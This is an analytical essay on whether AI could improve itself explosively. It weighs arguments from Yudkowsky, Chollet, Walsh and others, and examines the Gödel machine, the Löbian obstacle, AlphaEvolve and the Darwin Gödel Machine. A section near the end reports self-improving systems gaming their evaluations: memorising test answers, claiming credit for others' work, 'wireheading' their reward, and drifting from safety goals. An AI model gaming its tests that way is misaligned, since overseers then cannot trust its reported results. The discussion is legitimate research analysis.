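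If the equivalent of k is below 1, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, and self-improvement soon dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI systems add to a world economy that already reinvests what it produces, and growth speeds up gradually without any one AI pulling far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. Even this growth would be dramatic, since Hanson predicted that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1.

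Yudkowsky argues partly from a contrast with human history. People have long used the products of their intelligence, such as agriculture, science and computers, to make further discoveries, but always with essentially the same brain. Nobody could use the gains from the Industrial Revolution to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better basic methods of learning, whereas an AI could improve its own equivalents of all three. He therefore expects its growth to be much steeper than ours has been. Human IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, but as Chalmers points out, that would amount to only 90 points in 300 years.

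The contrast shows that a self-improving AI would have a feedback loop that people have lacked, but not how strong that loop would be. Since people got from farming to computers without better brains, one could argue that their progress came mostly from knowledge and tools, and that an AI would gain less from redesigning itself than one might suppose. Yudkowsky relies on human evolution for evidence that improvements to the brain itself bring large gains.

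He uses "folding in" to describe what happens to a growth curve when the thing being improved takes over the work of improving it. Suppose ten years of work at a steady human pace have produced an AI with an ability of 1. The table compares what happens if people continue at that pace with what happens if the AI takes over at the same pace and speeds up as its ability rises.

| How ability depends on total work | Ability after 30 more years of human work | Ability if the AI does the work |
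|---|---|---|
| Rises as the square root of the work | 2 | 2.5 after 30 years |
| Rises in proportion to the work | 4 | about 20 after 30 years |
| Rises as the square of the work | 16 | infinite after 10 years |

The AI does better than the people in every row. In the top row, it improves by the same amount each year, even though it reinvests everything. In the middle row, its growth is exponential. In the bottom row, its ability would become infinite within the ten years, so the model must break down before then.

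Yudkowsky thinks that evolution followed a curve like the middle row or somewhat steeper. He therefore expects that an AI left to improve itself will either get stuck, because it is too weak to make useful changes, or break through into rapid growth, and that outcomes in between are unlikely. This is reasonable if he is right about the curve. If the true curve is more like the top row, an AI could keep improving itself indefinitely at an unremarkable pace.

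On Yudkowsky's account, the breakthrough does not need anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine, since an AI could be excellent at computer science but poor at other things, such as charming people. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold lies well above a program that optimises other programs, and well below an AI as talented as the mathematician John von Neumann that ran very fast and pursued many lines of research at once.

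### Possible, but how soon?

The induction shows, at most, that each system could build the next. To conclude that this would happen soon, Chalmers adds a separate premise, that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The speed of the explosion depends on how long each generation takes. At a gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold gain would take about four years if each generation took a month, and 980 years if each took twenty years.

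The first self-sustaining uranium pile, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much waiting time matters. Its k was 1.0006, and Yudkowsky notes that its neutrons doubled every two minutes, which left the physicists ample time to shut it down. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the pile needed these late neutrons to get above 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times as fast, with the same return on each neutron.

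Whether ability can reach infinity by a finite date also depends on generation time. Ord shows that it can if the generations shorten fast enough, even when each one adds only the same fixed amount. Chalmers starts with Solomonoff's doubling of speed at each step and adds a 10% gain in intelligence, so that in the model speed and intelligence both become infinite within the same four years.

An AI that could choose between improvements would have reason to prefer quick ones. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1% in an hour. If the second could be reinvested every hour, it would grow about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to start by rewriting its own code and renting more computers, and to leave new chip factories for later. Nobody knows how many such quick improvements there are. Yudkowsky says it might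 take months or years, or days or seconds, to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence.

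## The case that the improver and the thing improved are different

The bootstrapping objection and the argument for an explosion both depend on the assumption that the ability doing the improving is the same as the ability being improved. Some critics deny this. Walsh argues that improving AI is a different skill from the ones at which AI systems get better. Chiang, Naam and the AI researcher François Chollet argue that the improver is a different agent, a whole civilisation with its tools. On either view, an AI could become much more intelligent than its makers without speeding up AI research much.

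### A different skill

Walsh's speech recognition example comes from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. By 2016 it had dramatically improved speech recognition, computer vision and several other fields. The gains came largely from larger data sets and larger networks, which needed more processing power. Any improvements to deep learning itself came from people. Walsh adds that learning algorithms often reach a limit on a particular task, after which further tuning doesn't help.

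Walsh makes the same point about people, who find it much easier to improve at one task than at learning in general. Average IQ scores have risen only slowly, and he thinks raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago. He suggests that electronic brains might have the same difficulty.

Speech recognition suits Walsh's argument because it is not part of an AI researcher's job, so getting better at it does not feed back into AI. Programming does feed back, because it is a large part of that job. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs. AlphaEvolve has found improvements to the circuits of computer chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of what a neural network does when it runs.

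A system can also improve itself without changing its learning method. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its design stayed the same throughout, but as it played better, its games became better material to learn from. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think it plausible that language models already improve in a similar way, when developers train a new model on the output of an older one that has thought for a long time. Walsh is right that AlphaZero's skill at chess did not improve its algorithm, and AlphaZero could not use that skill to design a better version of itself. But it did not need a better algorithm to improve at chess.

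Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligent system by definition surpasses people in every field, including AI research, so it will improve intelligence if that is possible. Like Good's argument, this reply derives skill at AI research from the definition of superintelligence, so it does not apply to a machine that is merely very good at most other things. Yampolskiy calls the objection he is answering "probably the strongest" of Walsh's.

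An AI might also have some of an AI researcher's skills and lack others. Ord warns against treating AI research as just programming or hill-climbing (making small changes to a system and keeping the ones that help). Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, spot the conceptual problems that matter, and occasionally invent a new kind of system. In mid-2026 he judged that AI systems had not yet demonstrated these abilities.

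How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year. Genewein and colleagues attribute this largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If that pattern holds, AI systems could improve a lot through hill-climbing. Ord accepts that growth could be explosive if small changes are enough, but he doubts they will be.

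### Why a compiler stops after one turn

A compiler may make a program faster, but it must not change what the program does. This is why the compiler in Chiang's example became faster only once. Its faster version applied the same optimisations as before, and to invent a new optimisation, it would have had to understand what programs do and why.

Yudkowsky has considered a variant in which speed does help. Suppose the compiler has to stop searching for optimisations at a time limit, before it has tried them all. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the new version can search 20% more in the same time. Assuming gains are proportional to the amount of searching, the next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that 24.8%, and the series levels off at 25%. On the same assumption, a compiler that gained 50% on its first pass would level off at twice its original speed, and one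 that gained 100% would never level off. Speed and the ability to find optimisations are still different things here, but speed contributes to that ability, and the size of the contribution determines whether the gains level off.

Yampolskiy has a stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. He says that a system that buys more memory performs better but is no better at improving itself, and that it would have to engineer a faster type of memory to qualify. The example of the compiler with a time limit suggests that his definition is too strict, because extra memory, like extra speed, might help a system find the next improvement.

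### Civilisation as the improver

In a 2010 passage quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Naam argued that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of groups of people who work together, usually with help from software and vast stores of knowledge. At Intel, for example, teams design faster chips, which go into the computers that Intel uses for design. Those computers then run better simulations and take over more of the engineers' work. Yet this has not led to runaway growth. Naam points out that Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all growing by smaller percentages over time, and that the same was true of Intel and most other large technology companies.

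Vinding adds that even these companies are a small part of the world economy and depend on the rest of it. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware and energy would become the limits on progress. On this view, whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

Chiang's essay likewise says that recursive self-improvement occurs "at the level of human civilization as a whole" rather than in individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, disputes one of his assumptions but agrees with him on this point, and mentions the medieval scholar Bernard of Chartres, who spoke of standing on the shoulders of giants.

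On this view, civilisation is both the improver and the thing improved. People make tools that make them better at making tools. An AI is one more tool, so a better AI speeds up civilisation's improvement only to the extent that this improvement depends on AI.

Company growth is fairly weak evidence for this, because a company's revenue can slow when it runs out of customers, even if its products keep improving at the same rate. Intel's loop may also have been weak. Faster chips gave its engineers better simulations but did not make them any cleverer, and Yudkowsky guessed that the sealed computers from 2018 would hardly have sped up chip design. In the discussion below *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he says much the same of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. According to Yudkowsky, the tools helped,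 but not enough to produce the next improvement much sooner. Intel and Engelbart are good evidence about loops in which people still do the thinking, but weaker evidence about a loop in which the product does it.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's replies

Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, made a fuller case in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found.)

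Chollet first argues that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. He says humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Yudkowsky replies that nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern in them, while the real world is full of patterns. He gives the example of predicting a biased coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far, does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works on coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin simply alternated between heads and tails. Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence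 is more general than an octopus's in this sense, which is why people could walk on the Moon. That is convincing, but a mind can be general without being good enough at AI research to improve itself.

Chollet also argues that a mind needs the right surroundings. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, so he expects little from improving a brain by itself, just as speeding up the conveyor belt would not increase a factory's output. Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience but sees no proof that it needs a lot. Human Go players learn from a huge number of recorded games and from stronger players. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, started with neither, and after three days of playing itself was far better than any human.

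Chollet also observes that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power or solve the major unsolved problems. Yudkowsky answers that humans are too alike for us to infer much from this about far greater intelligence. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the normal size and did not run 10,000 times as fast. Similarly, people could not have learned from studying the cleverest chimpanzees whether humans would ever reach the Moon.

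Chollet's main claim is that no individual could build an AI that surpasses human intelligence, because doing so takes billions of brains over thousands of years, together with books, computers, mathematics and science. He concludes that an AI produced this way will be no more able than one of us to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky thinks this relies on a general premise that when civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further. Chess and Go programs have shown that premise to be false, so he asks why building an AI should be different. He also recalls a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He says people often don't combine their abilities very efficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information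 between brains.

One candidate for the special case is judging whether a change has made a system more intelligent in general. A program can play Go against itself millions of times and learn from every result, because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable test of general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, which might stall if evaluation methods cannot keep up. Chollet's claim therefore looks stronger for research whose results are slow or expensive to check than for work like speeding up a program, which can be tested in minutes.

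Chollet also says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this startling. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast and have access to computers, and guesses that they might make progress 50 times as fast. His figure may be wrong, but Chollet's statement would be true only if progress hardly sped up at all.

Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are everywhere. Robots help build better robots, empires use their armies to gain more territory, and investors use their money to make more money. He says bottlenecks and opposition always appear, so these systems grow linearly or level off. He thinks science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially because people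 find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect inside a single AI.

The world economy refutes Chollet's general claim about self-improving systems, but it is poor evidence for an explosion because it grows by only a few per cent a year. Yudkowsky's explanation of slow science would matter more if true, but he offers no evidence for it here, and it is equally possible that discoveries have become harder to make.

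### Building the community as well

Hall gives a different answer, which accepts the critics' premise that a community can do what an individual cannot. A scientist can commit only so much to long-term memory before growing old and dying, while science carries on. Individuals also become less willing to change their minds. Hall's example is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener had to defend against the orthodoxy of his field. Someone who starts with the wrong assumptions may never find the answer, but in a community whose members make different assumptions, somebody eventually makes ones that fit, so Hall sees no limit to what science can learn. He argues that anyone who can build a machine of human intelligence can also build one that emulates the scientific community.

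The best reply to the view that civilisation does the improving is that, if building a better AI takes a community, developers can run a community of AIs. They would not have to wait thousands of years for it to grow, because they can copy the AI.

But copies of one system may make a poor community. Hall's argument depends on scientists having different assumptions, and a million copies of one AI have all had the same training. Genewein and colleagues say that human organisations gain both from working in parallel and from having members who specialise in different things. Today's groups of AI agents often gain only from working in parallel, since their specialists may be the same model with different instructions. Researchers don't yet know whether such groups can achieve more together than their members would separately. However, AI agents can exchange far more information than people can.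 An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would remove much of the handicap that Kasparov's opponents had.

A community may improve slowly even if there is no limit to how far it can improve. Human science has taken centuries to reach its current state, and Hall notes that even with a complete theory of mind, engineers would need years to turn it into working software.

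Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social. Among primates, it increased with the size of the group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language later let people build on what others knew without rediscovering it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could run a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the economy. Evans and colleagues call such steps earlier "intelligence explosions". They use the term for the appearance of a new social unit that thinks, not for years of AI progress within months. They consider the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", and expect the next explosion to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents.

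Some of their evidence comes from inside single AI models. Evans and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and found that the models did not improve just by thinking for longer. Their chains of thought contained something like a debate, with questions and checks from different perspectives. Developers had not trained the models to do this. Rewarding a model only for correct answers was enough to make such exchanges more common. The researchers showed, by prompting and amplifying these exchanges, that they helped to explain the models' accuracy on hard problems.

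This supports the claim that good reasoning has a social structure, but it also suggests that one model can supply much of that structure by itself. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and combine the results. A single company's data centre might therefore contain a whole research community. An intelligence explosion could then take place inside one company even if intelligence is as social as they say.

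The history of civilisation may also be a poor guide to how fast such a community could progress. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for intelligence to build on itself: changes to the design of the mind, knowledge and tools that others can reuse, and division of labour. Einstein, they remark, could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Human brains have changed slowly, so people have relied on the other two. So Chiang, Naam and Chollet are largely right about how people became so capable, but AI systems could also build on their intelligence by changing the design of the mind.

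### When the two abilities partly overlap

The ability that makes improvements and the ability being improved can partly overlap. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds that pay 5% a year, reinvests 80% of the interest and spends the rest. The money still grows exponentially, but at 4% a year instead of 5%, so it doubles in about 18 years instead of 14. Similarly, if a fixed share of every gain in ability goes into making the next gain, the gains still compound, but more slowly.

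The effect is larger if skill at AI research falls further and further behind other abilities. Suppose that it rises by only about 5% whenever general ability rises by 10%, that progress is proportional to this skill, and that discoveries get no harder. Each doubling of general ability then takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the two abilities rose together, every doubling would take the same time. If skill at AI research never rose, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. When the abilities overlap only partly, AI would improve faster than it would without the feedback loop, but its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

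AI systems might also be able to do only some parts of AI research. If they did 80% of the work instantly, and people did the remaining 20% at their usual pace, research would go five times as fast. It could not go faster until AI took over some of the remaining work, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Even this might be an explosion by the definition Chan and colleagues use.

Yudkowsky had already predicted in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that self-improvement will either stall or explode, but his prediction is about a process that does all of its own improving. While people still do part of the work, one would expect a moderate speed-up. Developers can also deliberately increase the overlap between the improver and the thing improved by training AI systems in the parts of AI research they are worst at, so a feedback loop that starts out weak may not stay weak.

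## Whether a mind must understand itself to improve itself

The bootstrapping objection is strongest if a mind has to understand how it works before it can make itself more intelligent. More intelligent minds are probably more complicated, so each improvement would make the next one harder to work out. If trial and error is enough, an AI could keep improving for a long time without knowing why its improvements work.

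### Having the code without understanding it

People have access to their own source code, DNA, but do not understand how it creates their intelligence. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, takes this as a sign that even human-level ability may not be enough for self-improvement. He adds that a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. If the intelligence needed for self-understanding rises exponentially with a system's complexity, a system that fully understood itself at first could lose that understanding as it improved. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

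The DNA example shows that having the code is different from understanding it. It is weaker evidence that a lack of understanding keeps people from improving themselves, because they also cannot test a change to a gene as quickly as a programmer can test a change to software.

Yampolskiy also argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none for recording the result. Any memory it added would become part of the system and need modelling too. This rules out a system running a complete simulation of itself inside itself, but improvement rarely requires one. A programmer can speed up one function without simulating the rest of the program, and an AI can run a modified copy of itself on another computer.

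### Judging a more intelligent successor

A mind that produced a better successor by luck would still have to recognise it as better. Yampolskiy regards testing for intelligence above one's own level as an unsolved problem. Most changes bring losses as well as gains, so someone has to decide whether a version that is better at chess is more intelligent than one that is better at poker. Bugs too small to notice could build up over generations until they distorted the system's judgement of its successors.

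A judge can be much weaker than what it judges if the task has a checkable result. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can see which of two grandmasters won. A research plan that will take five years to produce results is harder to judge, because a weaker judge may mistake a persuasive plan for a good one.

### The Gödel machine

One way to be sure that a change is an improvement is to prove it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

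1. The machine starts with some ordinary method for acting in its environment, which need not be a good one, and a program that searches for proofs.
2. It also has a set of axioms. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a formula for success, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining life.
3. The search program generates pairs. Each pair consists of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that making this rewrite now leads to more success than leaving the code alone.
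4. When a proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the search program.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore shows that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that, within the limits of its resources and of what it can prove, the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum.

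Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a complete description of its own code from the start, yet it might never improve, because even with unlimited computing power it must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people could not do much with such an improvement either. But engineers often adopt a change because it worked in a trial, without a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, say that for most changes to an AI system a proof is impossible in practice. Their example is a tool for running tests, which should help a coding AI but may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

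### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another problem for machines that require proof. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, and it arises when a machine tries to build a successor that reasons by the same rules.

Suppose machine A carries out a plan only if it can prove from its axioms that the plan is good. A is considering whether to build B, a cleverer machine with the same axioms and rule.

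1. A cannot check all of B's plans in advance, because B is supposed to think of plans that A would not. A needs a general guarantee that B's plans will be good.
2. A knows that B will carry out a plan only after proving that the plan is good.
3. So A has to prove that whenever its axioms allow a proof that a plan is good, the plan really is good. In other words, it has to prove that its own axioms are trustworthy.
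4. Löb's theorem says that a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if statement P has a proof here, then P is true" only if it can already prove P.

A can therefore vouch for one of B's plans only if it can prove for itself that the plan is good, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer machine.

To see why the theorem is plausible, let P be the false statement 1 = 2. A system that proved "if 1 = 2 has a proof in this system, then 1 = 2" would in effect have proved that it contains no proof of 1 = 2, and so that it is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

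A could avoid this problem by having one more axiom than B, stating that B's axioms are trustworthy. But B's own successor would then need weaker axioms than B's. A machine that began with a stack of 100 such axioms could approve a chain of at most 100 successors.

The obstacle applies only to machines that require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents could trust their successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind. Small doubts can still add up. If each machine is 99% sure of its successor and the risks are independent, a chain of 100 successors has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake.

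Much of the interest in this problem comes from a concern about goals. LessWrong's *tiling agents* asks how an agent can trust that its successors, and their successors, will keep goals similar to its own. An AI that cared about this might refuse to build a successor, as Good's selfish machine might, but an AI that did not care, or whose developers did not, could go ahead without proof. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a better argument that safe self-improvement is difficult than that self-improvement in general is.

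### Designers that do not understand their designs

Evolution produced the human brain without understanding it. Living things varied, and those whose differences helped them survive left more descendants. But this took an enormous number of trials, most of which failed.

Training a neural network doesn't require an explanation of how the finished network works either. It requires a measure of error and a way to find small changes that reduce it. For example, a network might have a single adjustable number, w, and multiply its input by w. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the network's answer is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus shows that the error falls as w rises, at an initial rate of 16 per unit of w. Training moves w by a fixed fraction of that rate, here a tenth, so w becomes 2.6 and the error falls to 0.64. After another step, w is 2.92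 and the error is about 0.03. The network now comes close to multiplying by 3, although nobody programmed that number into it. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and their developers mostly cannot explain what a particular one does.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel nevertheless call self-understanding the one absolute prerequisite for an explosion. They think an AI would meet it almost automatically, because some of the people who made the AI would understand its design, and an AI with the full range of human abilities could understand it too. They admit that an AI just clever enough for household work might not. In their view, the explosion starts when a "sufficiently well qualified" AI begins work at an AI laboratory.

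Their argument holds for the training method but not for the trained network. Developers understand the code that trains a language model far better than they understand the resulting model. They improve AI mainly by changing the training method and testing the result, so an AI that understood the code as well as they do could take over their work without understanding itself in Yampolskiy's sense. Self-understanding is therefore not a special barrier to self-improvement, but this doesn't show that the AI would make progress any faster than the developers did. Loosemore and Goertzel add that an AI that found its own software too complicated could leave it unchanged and move to faster hardware.

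### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, combines a trained network with something like natural selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program.
2. AlphaEvolve chooses an earlier version to improve and a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
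3. A language model proposes changes to the code. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, provided a large number of ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro provided occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it. It can start with easy tests, so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. Promising versions go into a database with their scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

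*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model to mutation and the evaluator to natural selection. Unlike natural mutations, the model's changes are educated guesses. FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, used small models and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain far more information, so better models don't fully explain the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that even partly understanding a problem reduces the number of trials needed.

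One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Training involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which chips do by cutting the grids into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the grids, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, timing each candidate on real chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of the grid shapes they had collected for the search and the other half to check that the rule worked on new shapes. The new rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers would have needed several months.

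The two percentages imply that the multiplication program took up only about 5% of the training time, so training would have been only that much shorter even if AlphaEvolve had made the program infinitely fast. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

AlphaEvolve used Gemini's skill at writing code, together with the search procedure and an evaluator that people had designed, to make Gemini's training more efficient. That alone doesn't make the next Gemini better at writing code. Google would have to use the savings for something that does, such as more training. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model, so there is a feedback loop, but they describe the gains as moderate and say that each cycle takes months. If every cycle took six months and cut training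 time by 1%, halving the training time would take nearly 35 years.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because AlphaEvolve can work on many parts of the system and its gains are sometimes much larger. Google DeepMind's 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to help design their next AI chips. Novikov and colleagues also suggested training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which could make the models themselves more capable.

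### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replaces the proof with a test. It works on a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read, edit and run code. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They then ran 80 rounds of the following procedure:

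1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent examines records of its own performance on programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive and attempts 50 more. The best agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, attempt a further 140.

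For example, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task, then use a language model to choose the best one. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive was useful because some changes helped only later. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only the current best agent would have abandoned that lineage.

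In this case, the agent relied on largely the same ability it was improving, because changing a coding agent is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved in the early rounds, but its gains soon tapered off. This is some of the most direct evidence that improving the agent that makes the changes helps, at least over 80 rounds.

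But the agents' reasoning came from the language model, which stayed the same throughout. The table shows how the original agent and the best one performed on SWE-bench when Zhang and colleagues ran them with different models.

| Language model | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

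The new code helped all three models, but it added 40 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 for o3-mini, so its value depended heavily on the model, which the system could not change. The system also could not change the procedure for choosing which agents to develop. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits what the system can achieve. They would like future versions to retrain the model too, but left this out because of the computing power it requires. Even without retraining, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

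Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of all its descendants. This makes sense because the agent that is best at programming tasks may not be the best at producing better agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and has improved its performance in more than one field.

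### The need for a good test

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both avoid the need for self-understanding by testing a large number of changes. This works only with a test that uses few resources and is hard to cheat.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes work that requires experiments by hand. The Oxford mathematician Simon Frieder told Scientific American in *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* that the system would probably apply only to a "narrow slice" of mathematical tasks. Writing the evaluator can also take considerable understanding. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The experts had to know what would count as a solution, though not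 what it would look like.

Smaller improvements also take more testing to detect. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks, and one is really 10 percentage points better. Testing each on about 200 tasks is enough to show the difference fairly reliably. If the difference is only one point, each needs about 20,000, because a gain one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many trials to detect. An AI with many small improvements to choose from could use most of its computing power to find out which ones were real.

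Cheating is a risk because the search rewards whatever raises the score. Eurisko's heuristic that claimed credit for other heuristics' discoveries was an early case. A program selected for speed might skip part of the calculation or memorise the test answers. When AlphaEvolve sped up another part of Google's software, Novikov and colleagues compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. Such checks are possible because the right output is known. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test leaves out something important, such as safety, a self-improving system could drift further from what people want with each generation. Yampolskiy expects sufficiently capable systems to "wirehead", or raise their own reward directly instead of doing the task.

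There is no quick test of skill at choosing research problems, because the results of a choice may take years and may depend as much on luck as on judgement. An AI trying to improve this skill in itself could not rely on thousands of trials, and would need some idea in advance of which changes were likely to help.

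## Whether faster thinking alone would speed up discovery

An AI that cannot find a way to think better may still be able to think faster, for example by moving to faster chips. Walsh argues that this would achieve little, because a dog that thought faster would still not play chess.

### The fast-thinking dog

In an extract on Scroll.in from his later book *2062*, Walsh adds that the dog would still dream of chasing squirrels and sticks, and could not talk to its owner or compose a sonnet, partly because it has no complex language. He thinks human intelligence also depends on years of experience, and he doubts that faster thinking can replace them.

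Yampolskiy replies that nobody has done the experiment. Trainers have taught animals to use sign language and do simple sums. With different methods and more time, teachers have taught complex behaviour to people with learning disabilities whom others had given up on. A dog's brain is a neural network much like a human one, he argues, so a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. He also mentions the Intel 286, an old computer chip that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up.

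The chip shows that speed is sometimes all that is missing, but a person would write its speech recognition program, and the faster chip would only have to run it in time. The dog would have to come up with its own equivalent. Speeding up only a dog's brain is also different from training the dog for thousands of years. Its trainer would still give lessons at the usual pace, so the dog would spend nearly all of its extra time waiting for the next one.

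Walsh's dog is a poor comparison for an AI that already has human abilities. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Walsh's argument looks weaker if engineers can emulate a human brain on a computer. An emulation of a chess player could play chess from the start, and faster hardware would give it longer to think about each move. The dog example shows that speed does not supply an ability that is missing altogether, but we can infer little from it about researchers who have the abilities they need and are short of time.

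### A thousand times faster

Hall's imaginary program, which has human intelligence and runs 1,000 times as fast as a person, could take a college course in 10 minutes, homework included. It could research and write a book in two or three hours. These figures assume that the program can do all the work by itself. If the book needed an interview with someone who would be asleep for the next eight hours, the wait would feel to the program like eleven months.

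Hall asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would do what one with an IQ of 140 would. He chooses 140 because he thinks a research scientist needs an IQ of about that level. He mentions the common belief that people like Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen, no matter how long they took. But he thinks at least some of the difference in IQ between people is a difference in speed.

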